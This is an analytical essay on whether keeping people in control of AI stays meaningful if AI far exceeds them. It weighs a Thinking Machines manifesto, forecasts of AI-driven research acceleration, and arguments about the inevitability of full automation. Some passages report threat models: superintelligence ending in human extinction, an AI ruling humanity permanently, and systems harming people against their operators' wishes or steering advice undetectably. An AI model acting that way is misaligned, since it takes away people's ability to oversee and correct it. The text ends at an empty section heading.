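# Keeping people in the loop when AI far exceeds them: is it still a meaningful design goal?

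## The question and the essay that raised it

Some AI companies treat human participation as a design goal. They want people to take part in the work, redirect it while it is under way, and adapt the underlying model to suit themselves. This goal needs little justification while AI makes mistakes that its users can spot or lacks information that they have. It would need more if AI outperformed people at nearly everything, because a person's contribution might then make the result worse or be only formal approval of work they cannot follow. Researchers and companies disagree about whether and when this will happen, and what would be left of the goal if it did.

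On 10 July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, published *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which argues for AI that extends "human will and judgment". A month earlier, in her first public appearance in 18 months, Murati had argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that the essay seems to assume that AI will not become vastly superhuman and that people will still be needed for most useful work.

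### The argument of the essay

Thinking Machines starts its argument from the knowledge people use in their work. A chef working out a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging a display pursues several aims at once, using know-how that an outsider cannot easily see. Much of this know-how is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to write it down. It is also local, since the restaurant across the street has different aims, and it goes out of date as customers react, so copying it into a central model once would not be enough. The company borrows the point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners fail because they lack dispersed knowledge, which more intelligence would not supply. On this view, a more intelligent central AI would have the same problem, so AI has to work alongside the people who keep producing the knowledge. The company's industrial example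 is Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back onto its production lines so that skill and understanding of the work would keep growing.

Thinking Machines then makes a large exception for chess and mathematics, where it accepts that AI needs no human participation to race ahead. The strongest chess engines learn purely by playing against themselves, and frontier models now solve long-standing mathematical problems on their own. The company's explanation is that both fields have a fixed, fully specified goal (win the game, prove the theorem) and no hidden information, since the rules are the same everywhere and the whole board is in view. It argues that outside such fields, "intelligence alone is not enough."

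This makes the thesis more modest than the title suggests. The thesis is that people are dispensable in some fields, but that most work is unlike those fields. Whether this is right depends largely on how much work has changing goals and hidden knowledge, and on whether that knowledge would stay hidden from an AI system that observed every shift in the kitchen.

The essay then treats participation as an engineering problem. Thinking Machines doesn't want to keep people busy for its own sake: "What a machine does reliably on its own ..." But a good system should also recognise when to act alone and when to ask, as a good colleague does. One of the two obstacles the company sees is the interface. A small text box followed by a long wait limits how much people can express about what they want and makes correcting course too slow. The company proposes models that handle live conversation natively,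 including the interruptions, gestures and changes of mind that people use with each other.

The other obstacle is measurement. The common measure of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and tracks how long a software task a model can complete without help. Thinking Machines expects that number to keep rising, but objects that it covers only what AI can do alone, not what people and AI can do together. The company offers no alternative measure because, it says, each organisation has to decide for itself whether AI sharpens its judgment and helps it reach its aims. That may well be right, but readers can't tell from the essay whether the advantage of working together is growing or shrinking as models improve.

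The company then turns to alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and conduct match what people want. It argues that values, like knowledge, are held by individuals and are hard to consolidate. If one lab sets the values of everyone's AI, whoever takes control of that lab gains a great deal of power, even if its founders meant well. Thinking Machines also describes a loop in which each lab uses its current flagship model to generate training data for the next one and to grade it, so each new model inherits the same character and every customer gets it. A prompt changes a model only superficially, so people who want to align a model with their own values need to change its weights, the numbers that training sets. The company concedes that anyone who can change a model this deeply can also do so for harmful purposes. On this problem it offers a research aim, safer models that remain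 under their owners' control, but no method yet.

The last step is about purpose. Engineers have taught machines to think, the company writes, but people must still decide what the machines should think about: what is worth wanting and making, and how to spend one's time. It rejects the idea that participation reduces capability or that ownership reduces safety, and regards both apparent trade-offs as technical problems that better design can solve.

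Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the essay's argument because it sells customization through a platform on which customers train models. Five days after the essay appeared, Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) announced a model with freely available weights. The lab built it for firms to fine-tune and admits that it is not the best model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Thinking Machines Inkling*. The essay acknowledges that the company benefits when its customers exploit what makes them distinctive. This interest does not make the argument wrong, but a lab without the strongest model has a reason to hope for a future in which a model's fit with its users matters more than its strength.

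### Jurkovic's objection

Jurkovic works on running evaluations, threat modelling and forecasting at METR, according to its staff page, *Nikola Jurkovic*. Thinking Machines criticises METR's yardstick. Jurkovic makes two complaints, and either could be right without the other.

Jurkovic's point about necessity is that the essay seems to leave out the possibility of AI vastly more capable than people, because it pictures people as still needed for most useful work. He thinks that possibility is close. In posts from late 2026, he gave a more than 50% chance that AI companies will start a loop of recursive self-improvement within three years, in which AI systems build better AI systems. (He also gave a more than 20% chance of a sane global agreement on AI development.) Someone with that forecast would expect a design philosophy that works only until AI overtakes people to last just a few years.

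Many people share this outlook. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls it the "superintelligence perspective" and breaks it into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Williams notes that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone could therefore accept the direction, doubt the speed, and conclude that human participation will remain useful for decades. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is close to that position. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he compares AI to the industrial revolution in scale and defends his account of its gradual effects "unless and until there is some future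 discontinuity", which is roughly the event Jurkovic expects.

The complaint is partly fair to the essay. Thinking Machines never describes a system that beats people at nearly everything, and it puts no time limit on its claim that cultivating an organisation's knowledge requires AI to work with people. But the Hayekian argument is meant to hold at any level of intelligence, so the company could answer that it has assumed nothing away and has argued that intelligence was never the scarce ingredient. It also considers a world in which AI does most valuable work with little human input, and regards it as a danger because governments and companies that need nothing from people lose their incentive to look after them. However, the essay gives no argument that the exceptions will stay few. A system that far outperformed people at nearly all tasks would presumably also be better at finding things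 out, including what the chef knows.

Jurkovic also complains that the essay mixes descriptive and normative claims. Events can prove the descriptive claim "People will remain necessary" false, but no benchmark result bears directly on the normative claim "People ought to decide what AI is for." When an essay mixes the two, a reader who agrees with the normative claim may come away believing the descriptive one. Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, describes the same pull in himself. He is upbeat by temperament, and finds that he is attracted to beliefs about AI by the type of person he would be for holding them. The reverse mistake is also possible, because proving that AI no longer needs people's help does not in itself give a reason why people should stop deciding things.

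Another company manifesto, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), separates the two kinds of claim more clearly. It also favours everyone holding the technology rather than a few institutions, but it opens by assuming that people will be able to use superintelligence "beyond human capacity" within a few years. Meta has its own commercial reasons for liking that picture. Still, its essay shows that one can argue for spreading control over AI without relying on the prediction Jurkovic disputes.

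### What the terms mean

People in this debate often use "in the loop", "steerable" and "under control" interchangeably. An arrangement is human-in-the-loop if a person must take part in, or approve, a system's decisions before they take effect. For example, a banking app may hold a large payment until the account holder confirms it. User-steerable AI is AI whose goals, values or behaviour its users can change by instruction, live correction or training. For example, a cook steers a recipe assistant by telling it to leave out peanuts, provided its recipes then stop including them. A system can have either property without the other, since the banking app's customer cannot alter how it works and the recipe assistant does not ask for approval.

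Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct or stop a system and have it comply. Cruise control is highly controllable because it stops holding the set speed when the driver touches the brake. The capability gap is how far a system's ability exceeds that of the person using or overseeing it. The gap is wide for a traveller who relies on a translation app in a country whose language she does not speak. She cannot tell a good translation from a bad one, but she can still stop using the app.

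"Superhuman" causes more confusion than any of these because it covers at least three situations. In the mildest, AI is better than its user at one task, as with the translation app. Even an enormous lead can be this narrow. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* reports that the game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at Go, chess or shogi in less than 24 hours of practice, starting with only the rules. This practice didn't give it the ability to do unrelated work, such as running a shop.

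A much stronger condition is that AI beats every expert at most tasks, though perhaps not by much. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses "superhuman" in a similarly modest sense, for systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". With a lead of that size, a good specialist could probably still follow most of the system's work, given time, and would still be ahead on some tasks.

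Jurkovic has in mind vastly superhuman AI, which outperforms the best people at nearly all tasks by a wide margin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" for roughly this in 2014. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. They also expect AI to be roughly equal to humans only briefly. They write that in Go, AI went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has a fixed goal and nothing hidden, the two features that Thinking Machines uses to explain its exceptions, so it is weaker evidence about settings that lack them, such as kitchens.

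### Three reasons for keeping people involved

People can favour human participation for quite different reasons. The performance reason is that participation improves the results. The safety reason is that it catches or prevents harmful behaviour by the AI. The self-government reason is that people should decide their own affairs even if AI would decide better.

Suppose a man with early prostate cancer has to choose between surgery, radiotherapy and waiting, and an AI system predicts survival and side effects better than any oncologist. It even predicts better than he can which choice he will be glad of in five years. That removes the performance reason for leaving the decision to him, since patients like him who overrule the system will on average end up worse off. But it is still his body, so the self-government reason remains. A surgeon who operated without his consent because the software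 was right would have wronged him even if the operation went perfectly.

The safety reason applies less clearly in this case. The man cannot check the predictions, and if someone had tuned the system to favour whichever treatment earns the hospital most, the advice might not reveal it. He could still refuse the operation, so his veto protects him a little, mainly against harms he happens to suspect. Now suppose he chooses radiotherapy, and software sets the dose for each session. He doesn't want to set the dose himself, but he has good reason to want a physicist in the room who can halt the machine if the dose looks wrong. Here the case for human control rests on safety and hardly at all on self-government.

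Thinking Machines gives some of these reasons more weight than others. Its argument from local knowledge is a performance reason, and its closing argument about purpose is a self-government reason. Its section on alignment is also mostly about self-government, since the danger it describes is that a few people or institutions will hold power over everyone else's AI. The essay barely discusses harm that an AI system does against the wishes of the people running it. Bensinger and colleagues consider that the main danger, because they expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to end in human extinction.

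A growing capability gap also affects the reasons differently. It directly threatens the performance reason, which depends on people adding something the system lacks. It both strengthens and weakens the safety reason, because a more capable system can do more damage but its overseer is less likely to notice anything wrong. The self-government reason never depended on people deciding better, so no gap can invalidate it, though a wide one might leave it with little practical meaning. A patient who always takes the machine's advice, and would be foolish not to, still has the right to choose, but that right makes little difference to his treatment.

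In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) worries about that emptiness across a whole society and argues that even optimistic visions of advanced AI leave little room for self-determination. She recounts a conversation with a man building AI at one of the big labs, who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently and saw no alternative once superintelligence exists. This is one conversation, but after three weeks in San Francisco she had found the attitude common. The man also told her he would prefer a different outcome, so he was separating prediction from recommendation, the two kinds of claim that Jurkovic accuses Thinking Machines of mixing.

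## Predictions and wishes about a human future

Jurkovic complains that the Thinking Machines essay mixes what will happen with what should happen. This is easy to check because the essay makes many short, flat statements. Most are predictions, value claims, plans or conditionals (claims about what follows if something else holds), and each kind can fail in a different way. No event alone can refute a value claim, but people sometimes give one up when they see what it commits them to. A plan is neither true nor false, but its makers can abandon it or carry it out badly.

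| Statement by Thinking Machines | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "The future worth building is human" | Value claim | No event alone, but perhaps an argument that people would live far worse under their own judgment than under an AI's, and that this matters more |
| "the best organizations will make the fullest use of both" (human knowledge and machine intelligence) | Prediction | Organisations that run on AI alone keep outperforming those that combine it with skilled people |
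| "For artificial intelligence to benefit from distributed knowledge, it must itself be distributed" | Conditional | One central system learns what chefs and shopkeepers know and uses it as well as locally trained systems do |
| "We build tools that enable people to make AI their own" | Plan | The company stops, or its customers train models and find that the behaviour they care about has not changed |
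| "what they should think about must remain with us" | Value claim | An argument that people have no special claim to set the aims of AI |
| "we get to choose which one to take" (of the roads to different futures) | Descriptive claim | Competition leads to the same future whatever developers, customers and governments decide |

Sorting them takes some interpretation. If "the best organizations" means the most successful ones, the sentence is a forecast that can be checked against market results. If it means the most admirable ones, the sentence is close to a value claim, which market results could not refute. The line "Deciding what it should do is up to us" in the essay's opening is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that people actually decide what AI does, or that they have a right to. Both are roughly true at present, so a reader has no reason to notice the difference. It would matter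 in a company where an AI system picked every project and the board always approved. The directors would still have the right to decide, but the sentence would be false as a description of how the company works.

Other developers write this way too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, made a value claim when they wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and a prediction when they wrote that deciding what is worth doing will be a key long-term role for people. In October 2025, the company had set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In their later post, Altman and Pachocki expected only that AI might by then do a significant fraction of the research "in tandem with our own researchers". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*,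 it is an open question whether the reasons for the change were technical or societal. If they were technical, OpenAI has revised a forecast and could revise it back after the next good result. Such a result would make no difference if the reasons were societal, because OpenAI would then have changed its mind about what to build.

### Two steps that do not follow

Mixing predictions with wishes does harm only when someone infers one from the other, for example by concluding that something will happen because it would be good. Thinking Machines never does this outright, but it comes close when it calls the apparent trade-offs of human involvement "technical challenges to solve", because some technical challenges have no solution. People wanted perpetual motion machines for centuries, but that was no evidence that anyone could build one. To support its optimism about the interface, the company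 says that the same training that makes a model smarter can also make it a better collaborator. That is a further empirical claim, and the essay offers no results to support it.

The opposite inference is that because something will happen, there is no point wanting otherwise. The standard objection goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morality move without warning from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, and he could not see how anyone could deduce the second from the first. Philosophers still dispute exactly what he meant, but the lesson they usually draw, known as the is-ought gap, is that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone should do. If machines will run every restaurant kitchen by 2035, whether chefs should welcome this depends on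 a further premise, such as "people ought to have cheaper meals" or "cooks ought to be able to practise their craft", and these two premises support opposite answers.

Facts can still limit what people ought to do, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If nothing could prevent full automation, nobody would be obliged to prevent it, which is probably why giving in to the inevitable feels sensible. But people could still regret it, prepare for it, delay it or influence the form it takes. *On Inevitability* (2026) makes the point about timing by noting that everyone will die someday, which is no reason to die today. It also notes that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, and proposes attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable". Evidence can bear on the claim that something is inevitable within ten years. Without a date, the claim might be true, but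 a 40-year-old chef could learn nothing from it about the rest of her career.

### The case that full automation is inevitable

Technological determinism is the view that people's choices hardly alter the course of technology, and that this course largely determines how societies turn out. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, apply this view to AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them is false, because replacements will come whatever anyone prefers.

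Their argument starts with inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with each other also developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigated farms, street grids, tax collectors and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that problems often have only one efficient solution, and that societies find it once they have the prerequisites.

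They then explain why people have managed to hold some technologies back. They argue that nuclear power could be restrained because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitutes, and states stockpiled them despite efforts to stop their spread. One generation of restraint on human cloning is little evidence against their view, because cloning's competitive benefits would take many decades to arrive. They group AI with nuclear weapons because its benefits would be large and quick, and a country that refused it would fall behind.

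The last step is meant to show why AI that works with people won't be enough. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The person is the bottleneck, and Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of virtually every job. They disagree with Thinking Machines on this factual question. Cleaning a room is a fairly fixed task with everything in view, which makes it more like chess than like inventing a recipe. If most work is like inventing recipes, the person may be a source of information as well as a bottleneck. Barnett and colleagues also conclude that the creation of AI that replaces workers is inevitable, but their premise that it will "likely" be far more competitive supports at most the conclusion that its creation is likely.

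Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers them point by point. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which wants to give individuals AI models aligned to them alone, so his commercial interest is opposite to Mechanize's. On convergence, he points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians put this down to a lack of animals to pull carts, but people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The example shows that a society can ignore a useful technology for a very long time. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because the Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either and nobody lost a market by doing without them.

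Drago also objects that nothing could refute the thesis, because its defenders count every powerful technology people develop as confirmation and decide that any technology people hold back offered no decisive advantage after all. This is a little too harsh, because one can judge in advance whether a technology has substitutes and how soon it would bring benefits. But Barnett and colleagues apply these tests only to cases whose outcome they already know. Their best case, nuclear weapons, is also mixed. States failed to forgo them, but the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak and no state has used one in war since 1945. People evidently had some control over what happened after the invention.

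His best evidence is renewable energy. For years, solar and wind power could not compete with coal. Governments and investors paid for them anyway, and production at scale brought the costs down until they could. This did not require banning coal first. A company like Thinking Machines would have to do roughly the same with AI that works alongside people, by building it early, selling a lot of it and improving it until it can compete. The analogy is limited because solar panels turned out to have a lot of room to get cheaper, and people disagree about whether a person working with AI has similar room to improve compared with a far more capable AI working alone.

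One of Drago's objections to Mechanize's essay is mistaken. The essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", and Drago replies that people who really thought full automation inevitable wouldn't need to recruit. But people can be sure that something will happen and still want it sooner. The invitation does imply that the date is open, because if engineers can bring full automation forward by joining Mechanize, they can also delay it by working elsewhere.

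### Whether it would be welcome

Barnett and colleagues recognise that someone could agree with their forecast and still want to delay it. They answer that the benefits will likely far exceed the downsides, and mention cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, an end to chronic pain and an age of invention. This value claim gives their argument the premise that Hume's gap calls for, but they do little to support it. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts much of the rest of their argument but criticises this part for taking up only a paragraph and a half and containing no evidence.

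The costs are missing. Drago supplies one by quoting Barnett's own earlier estimate of about a two in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 100 years. Drago also quotes Mechanize's answer, given elsewhere, that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale, so the wealth from automation will be widely shared. That may be right, but it is a second prediction, this time about politics, and the claim that people should be glad depends on it.

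Others in the industry seem not to rely on the value premise. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI, described a "silent consensus" among AI developers that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said the consensus exists not because people think this would be good but "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). This is one insider's impression, though it fits what the lab employee told Teslo. Ball rejects the consensus and adds that its adherents would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more joblessness than it has. That suggests they overestimate the speed of the change, but it doesn't settle whether the change will happen.

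A belief in inevitability can also be convenient. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. A convenient belief can still be true, and the opposite belief is convenient for Thinking Machines, which profits if customers think the future is still open.

Evidence about AI may not settle the matter. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change, more than as disagreements about the technology itself. The exchange between Mechanize and Drago partly supports this, since much of it is about Aztecs, aluminium and coal. But part of it does depend on facts about AI. Drago's argument would be much weaker if companies without employees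 started to beat companies with them in one market after another.

### A plan is not a forecast

Thinking Machines could reply to Jurkovic that it was setting a design goal, not making a forecast. A design goal is a plan, and a plan has to combine a view of what is good with a view of what is possible. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. On this defence, "the future worth building is human" is a shopping list, and the objection that the world may turn out otherwise misses its purpose. Plans also change what happens. A forecast that solar power would never compete might well have come true if everyone had believed it and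 stopped investing.

I think this is a good defence of the essay's tone.

The plan still needs evidence, because nobody can sensibly adopt a plan without believing that it could succeed and that their own efforts would make a difference. The essay's last paragraph states that belief as "we get to choose." This is a descriptive claim, and its truth depends a good deal on who "we" are.

Thinking Machines can choose what it sells, but whether its choice affects anyone else depends on competition. Suppose ten firms insure cars and all employ people to settle claims. One firm hands its claims to AI and cuts its prices by a fifth. Customers who care mainly about price move to it, and the other nine have to follow or shrink. The industry can end up without claims staff even though each firm was free to choose and none chose that outcome for the industry.

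If people made the settlements better, competition would instead favor keeping them, since a firm that dropped them would lose business. So where people improve the results, the market protects their participation, and no developer has to take a risk to keep them involved. Where they don't, keeping them involved costs money, and a developer who wants to do it needs customers who will pay extra or rules that bind its rivals. The claim that "we get to choose" therefore matters most where the argument from local knowledge has already failed, and the essay does not cover how the choice would hold up there. Ball, who shares the company's hopes, admits the difficulty. He said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, many basic tenets of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

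Binding rules are possible in principle. Altman and Pachocki propose an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow them down when necessary, which suggests that they don't expect one company's restraint to be enough. The Decoder notes a tension between this proposal and OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher. *On Inevitability* is more hopeful about regulation because it counts only two companies as really at the frontier, both in the same city, and says they need hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. A small number of companies with such high costs is easier to regulate than a large number with low costs, so this advantage may not last if the technology gets cheaper.

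The same essay addresses the objection that China will build superintelligence if the West does not. This objection treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building superintelligence regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built it. *On Inevitability* replies that superintelligence would destroy its builders too, so neither side gains by building it and both have reason to cooperate once they understand this. The reply works only if the danger is that great and both governments believe it. It also gives little help to Thinking Machines, because the prisoner's dilemma remains for the gradual loss of human participation. A firm that replaces its staff with reliable AI makes more money, and the harm falls on other people.

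Drago proposes instead to change what is profitable. He expects workers under threat from automation to become eager customers for tools that keep them competitive, and he thinks this demand would help the makers improve those tools quickly. But he warns that the demand depends on people having money to spend, and the market could collapse if automation takes enough jobs first. On his account people have a choice, but perhaps only for a while, and he admits he cannot guarantee success.

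### The argument with its premises separated

A repaired version of the Thinking Machines argument can support its conclusion with either better results (premises 1 to 3) or self-government (premises 4 to 7). It includes the safety reason only as a possible downside because the essay makes very little use of it.

1. *Descriptive.* Most valuable work depends on aims and know-how that people keep producing, and that AI cannot obtain without working with them.
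2. *Descriptive, from 1.* In most work, people and AI together will do better than AI alone.
3. *Normative.* Developers ought to build the kind of AI that gives the best results, unless something more important counts against it.
4. *Normative.* People ought to decide what AI is for, even if AI would decide better.
5. *Descriptive.* People will keep the power to decide only if they can take part in AI's work and change how it behaves.
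6. *Descriptive.* Developers can keep AI open to people in this way despite competition, whether alone or with the help of laws and agreements.
7. *Normative.* Keeping that power is worth whatever it costs in performance and safety.
8. *Normative conclusion, from 1 to 3 or from 4 to 7.* Developers ought to build AI that people take part in and can steer.

Premises 1, 2, 5 and 6 need evidence. Vastly superhuman AI would threaten premises 1 and 2 most directly. If those premises failed, premise 7 would become harder to accept, because people would give up more to keep deciding for themselves.

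## Trends and forecasts of superhuman AI

Jurkovic's objection matters little to a company selling tools today if vastly superhuman AI is impossible or a century away. Whether such AI is possible, when it would arrive, and how fast it would spread into ordinary work are separate questions, though people tend to argue about them as one. Someone can think it is possible and close and still expect insurers to employ claims staff in 2045, because insurers change slowly. Conversely, an AI system could take over most claims handling without being vastly superhuman at anything, if it were adequate and very cheap.

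### Whether "superhuman" makes sense

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has no single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts and a pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone, but neither is smarter than a person in general. Kelly expected engineering trade-offs to stop any one mind from excelling at everything, leading to many specialised AIs. He doubted that thinking alone produces knowledge, since experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

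Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, but that doesn't rule out vastly superhuman AI. Athletic ability has no single scale either, yet one athlete could in principle beat everyone else in all ten decathlon events. Vastly superhuman AI would only have to outperform people at nearly all tasks. His bolder prediction, about trade-offs, has held up poorly, because companies now sell single general-purpose models that prove theorems, write software and plan experiments. Scores on different tests also rise together closely enough that the research group Epoch AI combines them into one index. Kelly's remark about experiments has held up best, and it is relevant to the debate, discussed below, over whether a shortage of computing power will slow AI research.

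The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Noema, 2024), she argues that calling a machine superhuman because it solves problems quickly reduces human intelligence to completing tasks, mostly those that markets pay for, and leaves out feeling, care and responsibility for what one does. She may well be right about the word. But an insurer can decide whether to keep its claims staff without settling whether the system is "superhuman", so Jurkovic could replace "superhuman AI" with "AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks" without weakening the argument. Vallor's argument has more force against the inference that AI should decide for us because it does our tasks better.

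Neither writer gives a reason to think that AI outperforming people at nearly everything is impossible. Most of the live disagreement is about timing.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence on timing is a study of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

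The published part of METR's estimate compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Their scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other choices of method give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

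METR also guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) is not the cause. Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and an unchanged pace otherwise. The unreleased scores of internal models rule out that interpretation.

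Many tests are becoming less useful for measuring AI progress as models approach the top scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, including Jurkovic, warn in the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling in the growth rate of AI capability implies a far larger effect on the people doing the research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means they are improving three times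 as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which gives

progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With compute unchanged, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she settles on a very uncertain estimate of ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. The match is less impressive than it looks because her estimate assumes that labour and compute count equally. If labour counted for two-thirds of the result instead of half, the initial range of four to nine times would fall to roughly three to five.

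In this calculation, people still do the research, only much faster. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So in late 2026 the performance reason for keeping people in the loop apparently still held at one of the companies where AI does the most research, but Jurkovic forecasts that this won't last.

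### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project became known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence in 2027. Five days after METR's assessment, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The group now gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

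They read METR's figures as implying that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even on its most aggressive settings, their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. So they tried several simpler methods and reran the August model with its settings unchanged, keeping only the runs that fit METR's estimates.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
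|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on Epoch AI's index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
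| Rerun the August model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The forecast dates are closer together than the evidence justifies. Several of the methods rely on data from the same company, and staff may overrate how much AI helps them, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. The earliest date comes from the model that had just failed, and they could not determine why. That model gives a later date if it must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said the modelling could contain errors.

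They define the superhuman AI researcher milestone as, roughly, the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This compares AI alone with people alone. It leaves open whether people and AI together would still beat AI alone, which is the comparison Thinking Machines' argument depends on. Even if the forecast comes true on schedule, a few well-chosen people could still improve the results, at least for a time.

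In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to think. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. That would require a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the added labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better models. The recent speed-up is evidence against the view, held by some economists, that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the loop almost at once, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson still thinks runaway progress is far from inevitable. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis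 of the bottlenecks.

The speed of progress after AI research is automated matters because Jurkovic's objection concerns AI that is far ahead of people. If AI research became fully automated in 2027 but limits on chips then slowed progress for ten years, the result might be the modestly superhuman AI that Grace describes, whose work a good specialist could mostly follow. The case against human participation would be much weaker during those ten years than after rapid, unconstrained improvement.

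### How earlier forecasts have done

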